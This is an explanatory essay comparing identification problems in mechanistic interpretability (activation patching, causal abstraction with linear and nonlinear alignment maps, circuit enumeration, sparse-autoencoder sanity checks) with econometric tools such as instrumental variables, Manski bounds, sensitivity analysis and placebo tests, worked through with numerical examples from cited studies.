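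One study ranked the attention heads of four models in two ways. For the causal ranking, it scrambled the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the relation, then inserted a head's average activation from intact prompts. A head ranked highly if this made the correct answer more probable. For the second ranking, it compared each head's outputs across prompts. A head ranked highly if its outputs were more alike for prompts with the same relation, whatever the format.

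The two rankings selected mostly different heads. The top five had no heads in common in any of the models, the top 20 shared at most four, and the top 100 shared between 6 and 39.

Opiełka and colleagues used steering to show what the first set of heads, the causal heads, carried. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with the word "salty", and added the heads' summed outputs from other antonym prompts. When those other prompts were open-ended English questions, the probability of "sweet" rose by 56 percentage points. When they were multiple-choice questions, the probability of the opening bracket of an answer option rose by 53 points instead. Adding the outputs of the second set of heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points with the open-ended English questions and by 35 points with the multiple-choice ones.

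These results are direct evidence of an exclusion failure, because the outputs of the first set of heads carry the format of the question as well as the relation, and inserting them changes the answer through both. A researcher who had tested only open English questions might have called these "antonym heads". Patching between formats identified the same causal heads, so their effect is not limited to one format, but they still do not represent the relation independently of format.

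The second set carries the relation more consistently but has much less influence. Adding its outputs helps mainly when the prompt already contains the relation. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads may detect the relation for others to act on, or may belong to a backup circuit. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish a backup from a component that the network never uses, because neither has an effect while the main circuit is working. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to disable the causal heads before patching the others.

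## Limits on the mapping between a network and an algorithm

A patching experiment usually concerns one component. Some researchers make a larger claim, that a network implements a particular algorithm, with each step carried out somewhere in its activations. They test such claims with causal abstraction, which requires that changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the matching part of the network have the same effect on the output. Researchers have to choose which part of the network matches which variable, and if any matching is allowed, the test is almost impossible to fail.

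### One interchange intervention

Psychologists use a task called hierarchical equality to study abstract reasoning in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. One algorithm for the task sets B₁ to 1 if the objects in the first pair match, sets B₂ to 1 if those in the second pair match, and answers 1 if B₁ = B₂.

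Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network that performs this task on inputs of 0 and 1. In a simplified version, four hidden units calculate

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃),

and the output is 1 if h₁ + h₂ = h₃ + h₄ and 0 otherwise. An alignment map translates activations into the algorithm's variables. Here it sets B₁ to 1 if h₁ and h₂ are equal, and B₂ to 1 if h₃ and h₄ are equal.

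An interchange intervention makes the same patch in the algorithm and in the network. The researcher sets one variable in a base run to its value from a source run, and compares the two outputs:

| | Input | B₁, B₂ | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Source | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Base with B₁ from the source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

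Changing B₁ in the algorithm turns the answer from 0 to 1, and so does replacing the first two hidden units in the network. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which the algorithm and the network give the same output after these interventions. The 16 possible inputs form 256 pairs, and the outputs agree on all of them when B₁ is mapped to the first two hidden units. If B₁ were mapped to h₁ alone, they would agree on 168, an IIA of 66 per cent.

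Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own units. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on hierarchical equality in which no grouping of units matched the algorithm, but a match appeared after researchers rotated the activations of a hidden layer. Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation automatically. It swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two runs, rotates back, and adjusts the rotation until the outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses this method to study how language models choose pronouns, and takes high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) to mean that the model faithfully implements the proposed algorithm. That inference is justified only if rival algorithms would have scored lower.

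### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations by training networks small enough that they could enumerate the candidates. The network in their first example had two hidden layers of three units each and computed exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They searched in two ways. The first search began with circuits, which are subsets of a network's units and connections that link its inputs to its outputs. They ran every circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 still computed exclusive-or perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", consistently with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. The second search began with two candidate algorithms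 and looked for groups of units that matched their intermediate steps with an IIA of 100 per cent. It found 159 such mappings, leaving out redundant ones, and both algorithms had some, so neither the algorithm nor its location in the network was unique.

Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to about 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing, and the circuit counts are lower bounds because the search skipped the densest circuits. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

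Changes in training affected the number of explanations but did not make any explanation unique. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, although the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates. Training to a very low error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted but not the number of locations for each. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but each circuit had so many more labellings that the total number of labellings rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

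But the counts overstate the disagreement. For one circuit in another exclusive-or network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 labellings of its five units. Some differ only in whether a unit computes "P or Q" or "P", where P means that the inputs are not both 1 and Q means that neither is 1. P is true whenever Q is, so the two labels agree on every input. Grouping the labellings that agree on every input reduces the 24 to six. These differ only in where the researcher divides each unit's activations into "true" and "false". For example, one unit's activation is highest when neither input is 1, lower when one is, and lowest when both are, so it can stand for "neither" or for "not both". A description that allowed three levels per unit would cover all six.

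The algorithms that matched this network were also very similar to one another. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for exclusive-or, and four of them aligned perfectly with the network, in a total of 12 ways. All four are versions of "at least one input but not both". Two differ only in that one negates the other's intermediate steps, and the remaining two contain a redundant step. The mappings differ on location, since "at least one" could be in either of two units, but the evidence for many incompatible *algorithms* in this network is weaker than the totals suggest.

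### A map for any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues matched variables to single units or groups of units. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may use any alignment map they like, provided that it is invertible, so that it can translate a layer's activations into new coordinates and back. They prove that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that meets five assumptions:

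- Countable inputs: someone could in principle list the inputs one by one, as with all possible texts.
- No lost information: different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Reachable outputs: in every layer, some activation leads to each possible output without a tie.
- Enough room: the network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
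- Success: the network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual architecture for language models, almost surely meet the second assumption when their weights are random and the arithmetic is exact. The third assumption can fail in theory but seems to hold for language models in practice. The theorem covers interventions that insert values the network produces on real inputs, with or without earlier interventions of this kind.

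An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how a map can create a match between a system and an algorithm. Suppose a system for hierarchical equality has two intermediate variables. D₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, but nothing later depends on it. D₂ is the final answer, which the system computes from all four inputs in a single step. A researcher can find B₁ and B₂ in this system by setting B₁ equal to D₁ and letting B₂ be 1 exactly when D₁ = D₂. The map is invertible, and both variables always have the right values.

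It also passes the intervention test. In the table, (D₁, D₂) is (1, 0) for the base and (0, 0) for the source, which the map translates into (B₁, B₂) = (1, 0) and (0, 1). Putting the source's B₁ into the base gives (B₁, B₂) = (0, 0), which translates back to (D₁, D₂) = (0, 1). The output changes to 1, as the algorithm requires. But the map computed this answer when it translated back and wrote it into D₂, and the system did not use B₁ to produce it.

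The proof does the same thing on a much larger scale. Since no two inputs share an activation, Sutter and colleagues can choose coordinates that each determine the whole input, so any variable can be read off any coordinate. Swapping a coordinate between two inputs creates a combination that neither input produces, and the map can send these new combinations to any activations. They choose activations from which the network gives the algorithm's answer. There are always enough, because such activations are uncountable and the combinations are countable. The resulting map is in effect a giant lookup table, and editing through it exploits the network even more freely than the dormant-direction edits in the previous section.

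Proving that such a map exists does not show that it can be learned from data, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different complexity. The linear maps were rotations, with or without a reflection, and the nonlinear maps were invertible neural networks. On hierarchical equality, linear maps matched the two-variable algorithm much worse in the network's third layer than in earlier layers, which might suggest where the network computes B₁ and B₂. With nonlinear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. The most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80 per cent on a network with random weights.

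For one algorithm, IIA stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. This algorithm copies the first object into a variable and does everything else in one step. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99 per cent on those same examples, so their maps were probably too small to hold the lookup table for a larger set.

In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained two networks to do the same task with different algorithms. Given three pairs, each network had to decide whether the first two pairs both match or the last two both match. The first network was trained to check those two conditions separately and then combine them. The second was trained to check whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair matches, and to require both. The training placed each algorithm's variables in the second layer. In that layer,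 linear maps gave an IIA of about 100 per cent for the algorithm each network used, and only about 75 and 65 per cent for the other. Nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly for both algorithms in both networks, so a researcher using them could not have told which algorithm each network used.

They also tested language models on the name task from the previous section, in which a model has to supply "Mary" after reading that John gave something to somebody. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order A, B, A, B or A, B, B, A. They tried it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the larger ones learn the task. With nonlinear maps, randomly initialised models of every size reached an IIA of 100 per cent. These untrained models cannot do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the map must have supplied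 the missing ability.

Simpler maps became accurate as training proceeded. The largest Pythia model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A nonlinear map with eight layers scored almost perfectly before, during and after this learning, whereas maps with one or two layers did so only later in training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to 100 per cent only at the end.

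### Linearity as an identifying restriction

If the alignment map is unrestricted, perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) cannot distinguish between algorithms for the same task, so they all belong to one equivalence class. Requiring the map to be linear breaks up this class, which makes linearity an identifying restriction. Researchers often adopt it without justifying it. For example, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines alignment maps as invertible functions and then considers only linear ones.

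Requiring the mapping to be linear makes it possible for the test to fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports using a learned rotation to search two versions of a language model for the carry in four-digit arithmetic problems. Swapping the supposed carry produced exactly the right new answer in only 1.6 per cent of held-out cases for one version and 12.5 per cent for the other. This is evidence against a carry in a linear subspace at that point in the model, though the search may have missed a good rotation. It doesn't show whether the model stores a carry nonlinearly, stores it elsewhere or has none.

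But requiring the map to be linear does not guarantee a unique explanation. A map that leaves every unit unchanged is linear, so linear maps allow at least the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found when they matched variables to units.

Economists call a result identified by functional form if it depends on the assumed shape of a relationship. In the market example, suppose that weather affects both sides, so that it no longer satisfies the exclusion restriction, but that it enters demand in a straight line and supply as a square:

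- demand: q = 10 − p + 0.5w
- supply: q = 2 + p + 2w²

Then p = 4 + 0.25w − w² and q = 6 + 0.25w + w². The squared terms come only from supply, so the ratio of their coefficients, 1 divided by −1, is the slope of demand. The economist has recovered the right slope without an outside factor that affects supply alone. Now suppose that demand also curves slightly, with a term of 0.5w². The ratio becomes 1.25 divided by −0.75, or −1.67, the same wrong answer as the invalid instrument gave earlier. The first result depended entirely on demand responding to weather in an exactly straight line, an assumption few economists could justify. Some of the models that LaLonde tested on the training programme had a similar weakness, because they relied on an assumed shape for the distribution of errors.

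Requiring an alignment map to be linear selects an answer by assuming a functional form, as an economist does by assuming that a demand curve is straight. The assumption is no more credible than the reasons for expecting networks to encode variables linearly, but interpretability researchers have more reason to assume linearity than the economist does.

### Reasons to expect linear encoding

The best reason to require a linear mapping comes from the transformer's architecture. Attention heads and MLPs first normalise the activation, then multiply it by a matrix. That multiplication is enough to read a linearly encoded variable, but they need further computation to extract a variable encoded in a more complicated way. Geiger and colleagues mention a similar argument in neuroscience, where researchers take linear decodability as a sign that later brain areas can easily read the information.

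Studies of language models have found linear encodings of many variables, including sentiment, truthfulness and quantities in arithmetic. Geiger and colleagues point out that this work assumes linearity, so its successes are not independent evidence for it. They wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear encoding in a pretrained language model. If most searches use linear tools, this absence is only weak evidence that no such variables exist.

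The Pythia results are more independent, because Sutter and colleagues tried both kinds of map. Linear maps did well only once the model could do the task, as one would expect if the model had learned a linear encoding. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may supply some of the ability it is meant to detect.

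Several findings count against linearity, but some of them are compatible with linear maps. Researchers have reported that language models represent weekdays on a circle and numbers on a helix. A circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses this flexibility in Llama-3.1-8B by looking in an eight-dimensional subspace for the variable behind questions about weekdays.

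Csordás and colleagues found a harder case in small recurrent networks that had learned to repeat sequences of symbols. According to Geiger and colleagues, a vector's direction indicated the symbol and its order of magnitude indicated the symbol's position, so two appearances of the same symbol lay along one line. The number 37 stores a 3 and a 7 in a similar way. Dividing and rounding recovers the digits, but no rotation can separate them, because there is only one number to rotate. A researcher who searched these networks only for linear representations could wrongly conclude that the positions were not there. Because the networks were small, the result shows that training can produce such codes but doesn't show that large language models use them.

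### Other ways to restrict the map

Researchers who don't want to assume linearity could allow any map but penalise complexity, preferring the simplest map that works. It is hard to decide how large the penalty should be. Researchers who train probes debated the same question for years, since a complex enough probe can memorise whatever it is meant to detect. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, how long a description it needs, or how its accuracy trades off against its complexity, but never settled on a standard. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose the trade-off for alignment maps either. Comparing trained and untrained versions of the same model avoids part of the problem. The trained Pythia model needed a simpler map than the untrained one, whatever the right penalty is.

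One could also require a map to work on inputs that differ from its training data. In the main language experiment, the test sentences were new but contained names from the training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on new names, those for the randomly initialised model failed. For the trained model, the nonlinear map still worked perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. This test ruled out a false match without assuming linearity.

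But the success of this test depends on how the new inputs differ from those used to fit the map. In the experiment with two known algorithms, Sutter and colleagues also measured IIA on fresh inputs. Nonlinear maps still matched both algorithms, so new examples of the same kind were not enough to identify the wrong one. A better test would need inputs on which a map that had merely learned the task would fail, and nobody has a general method for choosing them.

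Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations. A network implements an algorithm if some translation in the class recasts its activations as variables that can be grouped to match the algorithm's. They argue that the choice of class should depend on what we want from computational explanations, especially prediction and generalisation. They note that, in the system that stores only D₁ and the final answer, B₁ corresponds not to a set of possible states but to an operation that fixes D₁ and changes how the system calculates D₂. They leave open whether such a system really implements the two-variable algorithm, but make clear that anyone who says it does has to accept this kind of correspondence.

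They also give a reason not to choose algorithms by accuracy alone. Suppose a network performs hierarchical equality correctly except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. An algorithm with this error built in would fit the network better than the ordinary algorithm. But the ordinary algorithm, despite its lower IIA, lets us say that the network *misrepresents* the pair, and it may predict more about the network in other settings.

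This account makes the restriction on maps explicit but doesn't establish which restriction is right. "The network implements this algorithm" then means that it does so under linear maps, or under some other class of maps, and readers need to know which class.

### Harmless and conflicting explanations

Some alternative explanations are compatible with each other. The four-unit network at the start of this section perfectly matches the algorithm for hierarchical equality with both variables. It also perfectly matches an algorithm that calculates B₁ and then does everything else in one step. Both algorithms are correct, but the shorter one leaves out a step that the longer one includes.

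*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) studies representations in which each concept has its own block of coordinates, as B₁ has h₁ and h₂. It proves that any invertible change within blocks, followed by any reordering of matching coordinates, preserves every causal abstraction built on those blocks, as long as the researcher updates the alignment map to match. Every other change breaks at least one abstraction, although it may leave a particular one intact. For example, replacing B₂ with a variable that records whether B₁ = B₂ breaks an abstraction, because setting B₁ to a constant while leaving B₂ alone then requires adjusting the new variable according to its current value. Researchers can use the theorem to decide which differences to ignore once they have the blocks, but they still need a restriction such as linearity to find the blocks.

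In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They compare explanations at a chosen level of detail because a vaguer explanation has more implementations. The vaguest explanation, "the network turns inputs into outputs in one step", fits every network with the right behaviour. Their definition also suggests that a detailed algorithm and a shorter one describe the same computation at different levels if every network that implements the detailed one also implements the shorter one. If some networks implement only the detailed algorithm and others only the shorter one, a claim that a network uses one rather than the other is informative.

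Sun and Toneva estimate whether the explanations of two models are equivalent without writing down either one. They make variants of each model by altering components that play no part in the behaviour, then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. Their score is near 1 if the activations do not distinguish the models, and near 0 if each model is always closer to its own variants.

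The first test used transformers built by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs that combined sorting and counting averaged 0.01, so the score also reflected how closely the algorithms were related. On the name task, the average was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. But models in a family also share an architecture and much of their training, which could also make their activations similar.

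By this standard, the two algorithms for three pairs really conflict, at least under linear maps, because the networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to use one did not implement the other. Under unrestricted maps, they do not conflict. By Sutter and colleagues' theorem, every network that meets their assumptions implements both, so the definition would count the two algorithms as equivalent, along with every other algorithm for the task. Sun and Toneva acknowledge this extreme case, and their score avoids it by comparing activations only through linear transformations.

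## Testing and relaxing an identifying restriction

A researcher may suspect that an identifying restriction is only approximately true. An economist may think that weather has a small direct effect on the demand for grain, and an interpretability researcher may think that most features are sparse but doubt that all are. Economists commonly respond in four ways: they report all the answers that a weaker assumption allows, work out how badly the restriction would have to fail to change the conclusion, compare results that rest on different restrictions, or repeat the analysis on data in which they know there is no effect. Each response has a near equivalent in interpretability.

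### Reporting every answer that fits

In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), the economist Charles Manski stated a "law of decreasing credibility": "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained". He starts with no assumptions and adds them one at a time, so that readers can see what each one contributes. Reporting a set of answers is an older practice. Lewbel notes that Tamer credits Ragnar Frisch with the first example, in 1934.

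Suppose that 40 per cent of unemployed people take a course and 70 per cent of them find work, compared with 50 per cent of the others. Nobody knows what share of the others would have found work if they had taken the course, but it must be between 0 and 1. If everyone took the course, the employment rate would therefore be between 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and 0.28 + 0.6 = 0.88. Likewise, if nobody took it, the rate would be between 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.30 + 0.4 = 0.70. The average effect of the course is then between 0.28 − 0.70 = −0.42 and 0.88 − 0.30 = 0.58.

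This is Manski's no-assumption bound. For a binary outcome, it always includes zero and has a width of 1, half the width of the range possible without data. If we assume that the course never prevents anyone from having a job, the lower limit rises to 0. If we assume that the two groups would have done equally well under the same conditions, as when a lottery decides who takes the course, the range shrinks to a single number, 0.20.

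The demand example works in the same way. The analyst who assumed that weather had no direct effect on demand got a slope of −1.67 instead of the true −1. A direct effect of c implies a slope of (c − 1.25) ÷ 0.75, so an analyst who assumes only that c is between 0 and 0.5 gets a range from −1.67 to −1. This range includes the true slope and can still be useful. Combined with the supply curve from that example, it implies that a tax of 2 on sellers would reduce the quantity sold by between 1 and 1.25. An analyst who assumes only that c isn't negative and that demand slopes down gets a wider range, from −1.67 to 0. Economists call these two assumptions sign restrictions, because they specify only the direction of an effect.

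With several shocks at once, economists usually explore the range by drawing rotations at random, keeping those in which each effect has the expected sign, and plotting the results. Baumeister and Hamilton (2015) showed in *Sign Restrictions, Structural Vector Autoregressions, and Useful Prior Information* that this algorithm gives some effect sizes more weight than others, without anyone having stated that preference. In a system of two variables, it draws an angle, and the effect of a shock is the cosine of that angle multiplied by a number that the data determine. Suppose this number is 1 and the effect must be positive, so every angle from −90 to 90 degrees is equally likely. A third of the draws are within 30 degrees of zero and give an effect above 0.87, although these values make up only 13 per cent of the range from 0 to 1.

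All the angles fit the data equally well, so more data would not correct the imbalance. With three variables, the algorithm draws all effect sizes equally often, but with more than three it draws small effects more often. A peak in the plot can therefore come from the sampling method alone and be mistaken for evidence. Baumeister and Hamilton want economists to state their prior beliefs openly and defend them.

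In interpretability, the nearest practice is to report all the features or circuits that fit. Researchers have enumerated them for very small networks, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) did so for small parts of real language models. It started from a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz wrote similar two-step questions, in which a model first has to work out that the main character is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, replacing the activations in each subset with those from a question about the first step alone.

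In Qwen3-1.7B, replacing all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 10 of 11 questions, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. For the *Lion King* question, replacing four of the 12 was enough. In three of the 10 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer, and in Gemma-3-1B this happened in seven of eight. A claim that one particular group of neurons carries the answer would be wrong in these cases. The subsets that change an answer may still share some neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the four smallest subsets that Yavuz checked by reading the model's output all contained the same two neurons. The search covered only the 12 selected neurons, so other subsets that change the answer may exist elsewhere in the model.

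Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched all the connections between components in GPT-2 for a circuit that completes a sentence with the right name, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, even with every other connection set to zero. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce.

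Because of the penalty, this pair shows how different two fitting circuits can be, but not how different they usually are. Ordinary circuit searches are also biased, for example toward circuits with few connections, so a sample of their results is no more neutral than a sample of rotations. The size of the set also depends on the test. Requiring a circuit to reproduce the full model's probabilities would probably exclude many circuits that only rank two names correctly.

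### How badly a restriction would have to fail

*Plausibly Exogenous* (2012), by Conley, Hansen and Rossi, gives a method for instrumental variables. It writes the outcome as

Y = βD + γZ + error,

where D is the treatment, Z is the instrument and γ is the instrument's direct effect on the outcome. The exclusion restriction says that γ is zero. Conley, Hansen and Rossi instead let the researcher choose a believable range for γ. For each value in the range, she subtracts γZ from the outcome and estimates β again, and then reports the combined range of all the confidence intervals. She can also give γ a probability distribution if she thinks some values are more likely than others.

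In the draft lottery, allowing for a direct effect γ changes the estimated effect of service on earnings from −436 ÷ 0.159 to (−436 − γ) ÷ 0.159, with a standard error of about $1,320. If γ is zero, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −$5,330 to −$155, so service seems to have lowered earnings. If γ can be anything from −$100 to $100, the combined interval runs from about −$5,960 to $470 and no longer rules out a gain. A γ of −$25 is enough to bring zero into the interval. The conclusion that service lowered earnings is therefore fragile if γ is negative, as it would be if men with low lottery numbers invested less in training, which Keane, a critic of the conclusion, had already suggested.

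*A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) relaxes the assumption in difference-in-differences that trends would have stayed parallel without the policy. One version of the method assumes that any divergence in trends after a policy is at most M times the largest divergence before it. Suppose that the gap between two regions' test scores never changed by more than 2 points a year before a reform, and grew by 5 points in the year after. Ignoring sampling error, the effect of the reform is between 3 and 7 points if M is 1, and it stays positive until M reaches 2.5. Readers can therefore reject the conclusion that the effect was positive if they think that the reform coincided with a shock at least 2.5 times as large as any in earlier years.

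Interpretability researchers mostly test sensitivity by changing settings, such as an autoencoder's random seed, dictionary size and sparsity level. The most thorough test of seeds is in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, which trained 96 autoencoders with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature in one reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75 per cent, but most features recurred in nearly every run or almost none. Deleting stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. A researcher could publish the recurrence rate beside each feature, much as an economist reports a standard error.

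The circuit that a discovery method finds can depend heavily on the method's settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) tested a Llama model on a number-comparison task. Changing how the method combined scores across prompts, and which replacement values it used, produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical one was only 0.086, where 1 would mean identical circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that rephrasing an input can also produce a substantially different circuit. By Leamer's standard, a claim about the exact connections in these circuits is too fragile to believe.

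But a single "robustness" score that combines changes to all these settings would be hard to interpret, because the settings have different meanings. Sparsity level and dictionary size are restrictions on the answer, so changing them resembles changing γ. The seed is not an assumption about the network, and disagreement between seeds means that the restrictions and the training together do not determine a single answer. Changing the replacement value changes the estimand.

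Choosing a believable range is also harder for a network. People who know about the draft can argue over whether $100 is too much for a direct effect on earnings, but few researchers could say whether a layer has 50 or 500 active features per input. Rambachan and Roth can use earlier years to set a scale, but a network has no earlier years to use. Changing the usual settings also does not test the assumption that features add linearly.

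Researchers could apply the method of Conley, Hansen and Rossi more directly to patching. If an edit raises the output by 3, and the other quantities it disturbs account for 0 to 1 of that increase, the intended concept accounts for 2 to 3. Measuring how much the edit changes those other quantities would help to defend the assumed range of 0 to 1.

### When independent checks share a flaw

A researcher with more restrictions than she needs for identification can check whether they agree. Economists call this an overidentification test, and Denis Sargan introduced the version for instrumental variables in 1958. If two instruments affect demand only through price, both should give the same demand slope.

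Suppose a fertiliser tax also shifts the supply of grain and has no direct effect on demand. Using the tax as the instrument gives the correct demand slope of −1, while using the weather gives −1.67. The difference shows that at least one instrument is invalid, but not which one.

Now replace the tax with hours of sunshine, s, which has the same flaw as the weather variable w:

- demand: q = 10 − p + 0.5w + 0.2s
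- supply: q = 2 + p + 2w + 0.8s

The market settles at p = 4 − 0.75w − 0.3s and q = 6 + 1.25w + 0.5s. Weather gives a slope of 1.25 ÷ −0.75 and sunshine gives 0.5 ÷ −0.3, both −1.67. The estimates match because each instrument affects demand a quarter as much as it affects supply. The instruments would pass the test however much data the analyst collected, and the slope would still be wrong. Matching estimates are good evidence only if the two instruments would be unlikely to fail in the same way.

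The test can also reject when both instruments are valid. If the effect of military service varies between men, two lotteries that bring different men into the army can produce different estimates, each correct for the men that lottery brought in.

Patching has an equivalent of this. A researcher can insert values from an altered prompt into a normal run and see what breaks, or insert normal values into an altered run and see what recovers. If the correct answer requires both component A and component B, breaking either one makes the answer wrong, so the first method finds both. Restoring only one doesn't bring the correct answer back, so the second method finds neither. If either component is enough on its own, the results are reversed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes this as a known difference between the two methods. Their disagreement gives information about how the components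 combine and doesn't mean that either experiment went wrong.

Agreement between checks is easier to misread, as another of Yavuz's experiments shows. Qwen3-0.6B chose between two capital cities, and Yavuz picked the 12 neurons whose removal seemed to matter most. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of the individual neurons added up almost perfectly. The same group also mattered when Yavuz reworded the questions, and zeroing it reduced the preference by 24 per cent on ten new questions.

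All these checks set the neurons to zero. When Yavuz instead replaced their activations with those from other questions about capitals, the model's preference hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant signal that the model depends on. There was no sign that they carried information about a particular city. The earlier checks had agreed because none of them could detect this problem.

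Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar problem with the measures researchers use to evaluate autoencoders. They trained some autoencoders normally and others with part of the model fixed at or near its random starting values. If high scores show that an autoencoder has learned the right features, the restricted versions should score much lower.

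| Measure | Normal training | Restricted training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These autoencoders were only partly random. In the version that reconstructed 0.79 of the variance, training could turn each direction by up to 37 degrees, enough to bring a direction perpendicular to a true feature to a similarity of 0.6 with it. When the random directions were kept fixed, the share of variance reconstructed fell to 0.58 and the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Even so, at one sparsity level these fixed directions predicted concepts as well as the trained ones, with a score of 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any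 given concept by chance.

High scores on all four measures are therefore much weaker evidence than four independent confirmations would be. Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on simulated data with 3,200 known features of widely varying frequency. Three of the designs reconstructed 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, even though they were given the correct dictionary size and average sparsity.

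### Random birthdays

A placebo test applies a method where there is nothing to find. The best-known example in econometrics concerns *Does Compulsory School Attendance Affect Schooling and Earnings?* (1991), in which Angrist and Krueger used American men's quarter of birth as an instrument for their schooling. Children born early in the year started school older and could legally leave after less schooling. Some versions of the analysis combined quarter of birth with year and state of birth, producing well over a hundred instruments.

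Bound, Jaeger and Baker (1995), in *Problems with Instrumental Variables Estimation*, assigned the men random quarters of birth and reran the analysis. The random quarters could not have affected anyone's schooling, yet on average the estimates implied that a year of school raised earnings by about 6 per cent, close to the ordinary regression estimate. With many instruments, the standard errors did not show that the instruments were irrelevant.

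With so many random groups, some contain men with slightly more schooling by chance. The method attributes these differences to the instruments. But men with more schooling also tend to differ in ability and family background, so the estimate has nearly the same bias as the ordinary regression that the instruments were meant to correct. The experiment shows that a plausible estimate from this procedure is no evidence that the instruments worked. It does not show that real birth quarters are useless, or that the true return to schooling differs from 6 per cent.

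### Random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a placebo test on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input, while others had random embeddings too. In a separate control, they gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, which removed any consistent link between words and activations.

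For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 features and then used each description to judge whether words marked in a text had activated that feature. In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. Reconstruction was often similar too. In the control, the descriptions worked little better than chance.

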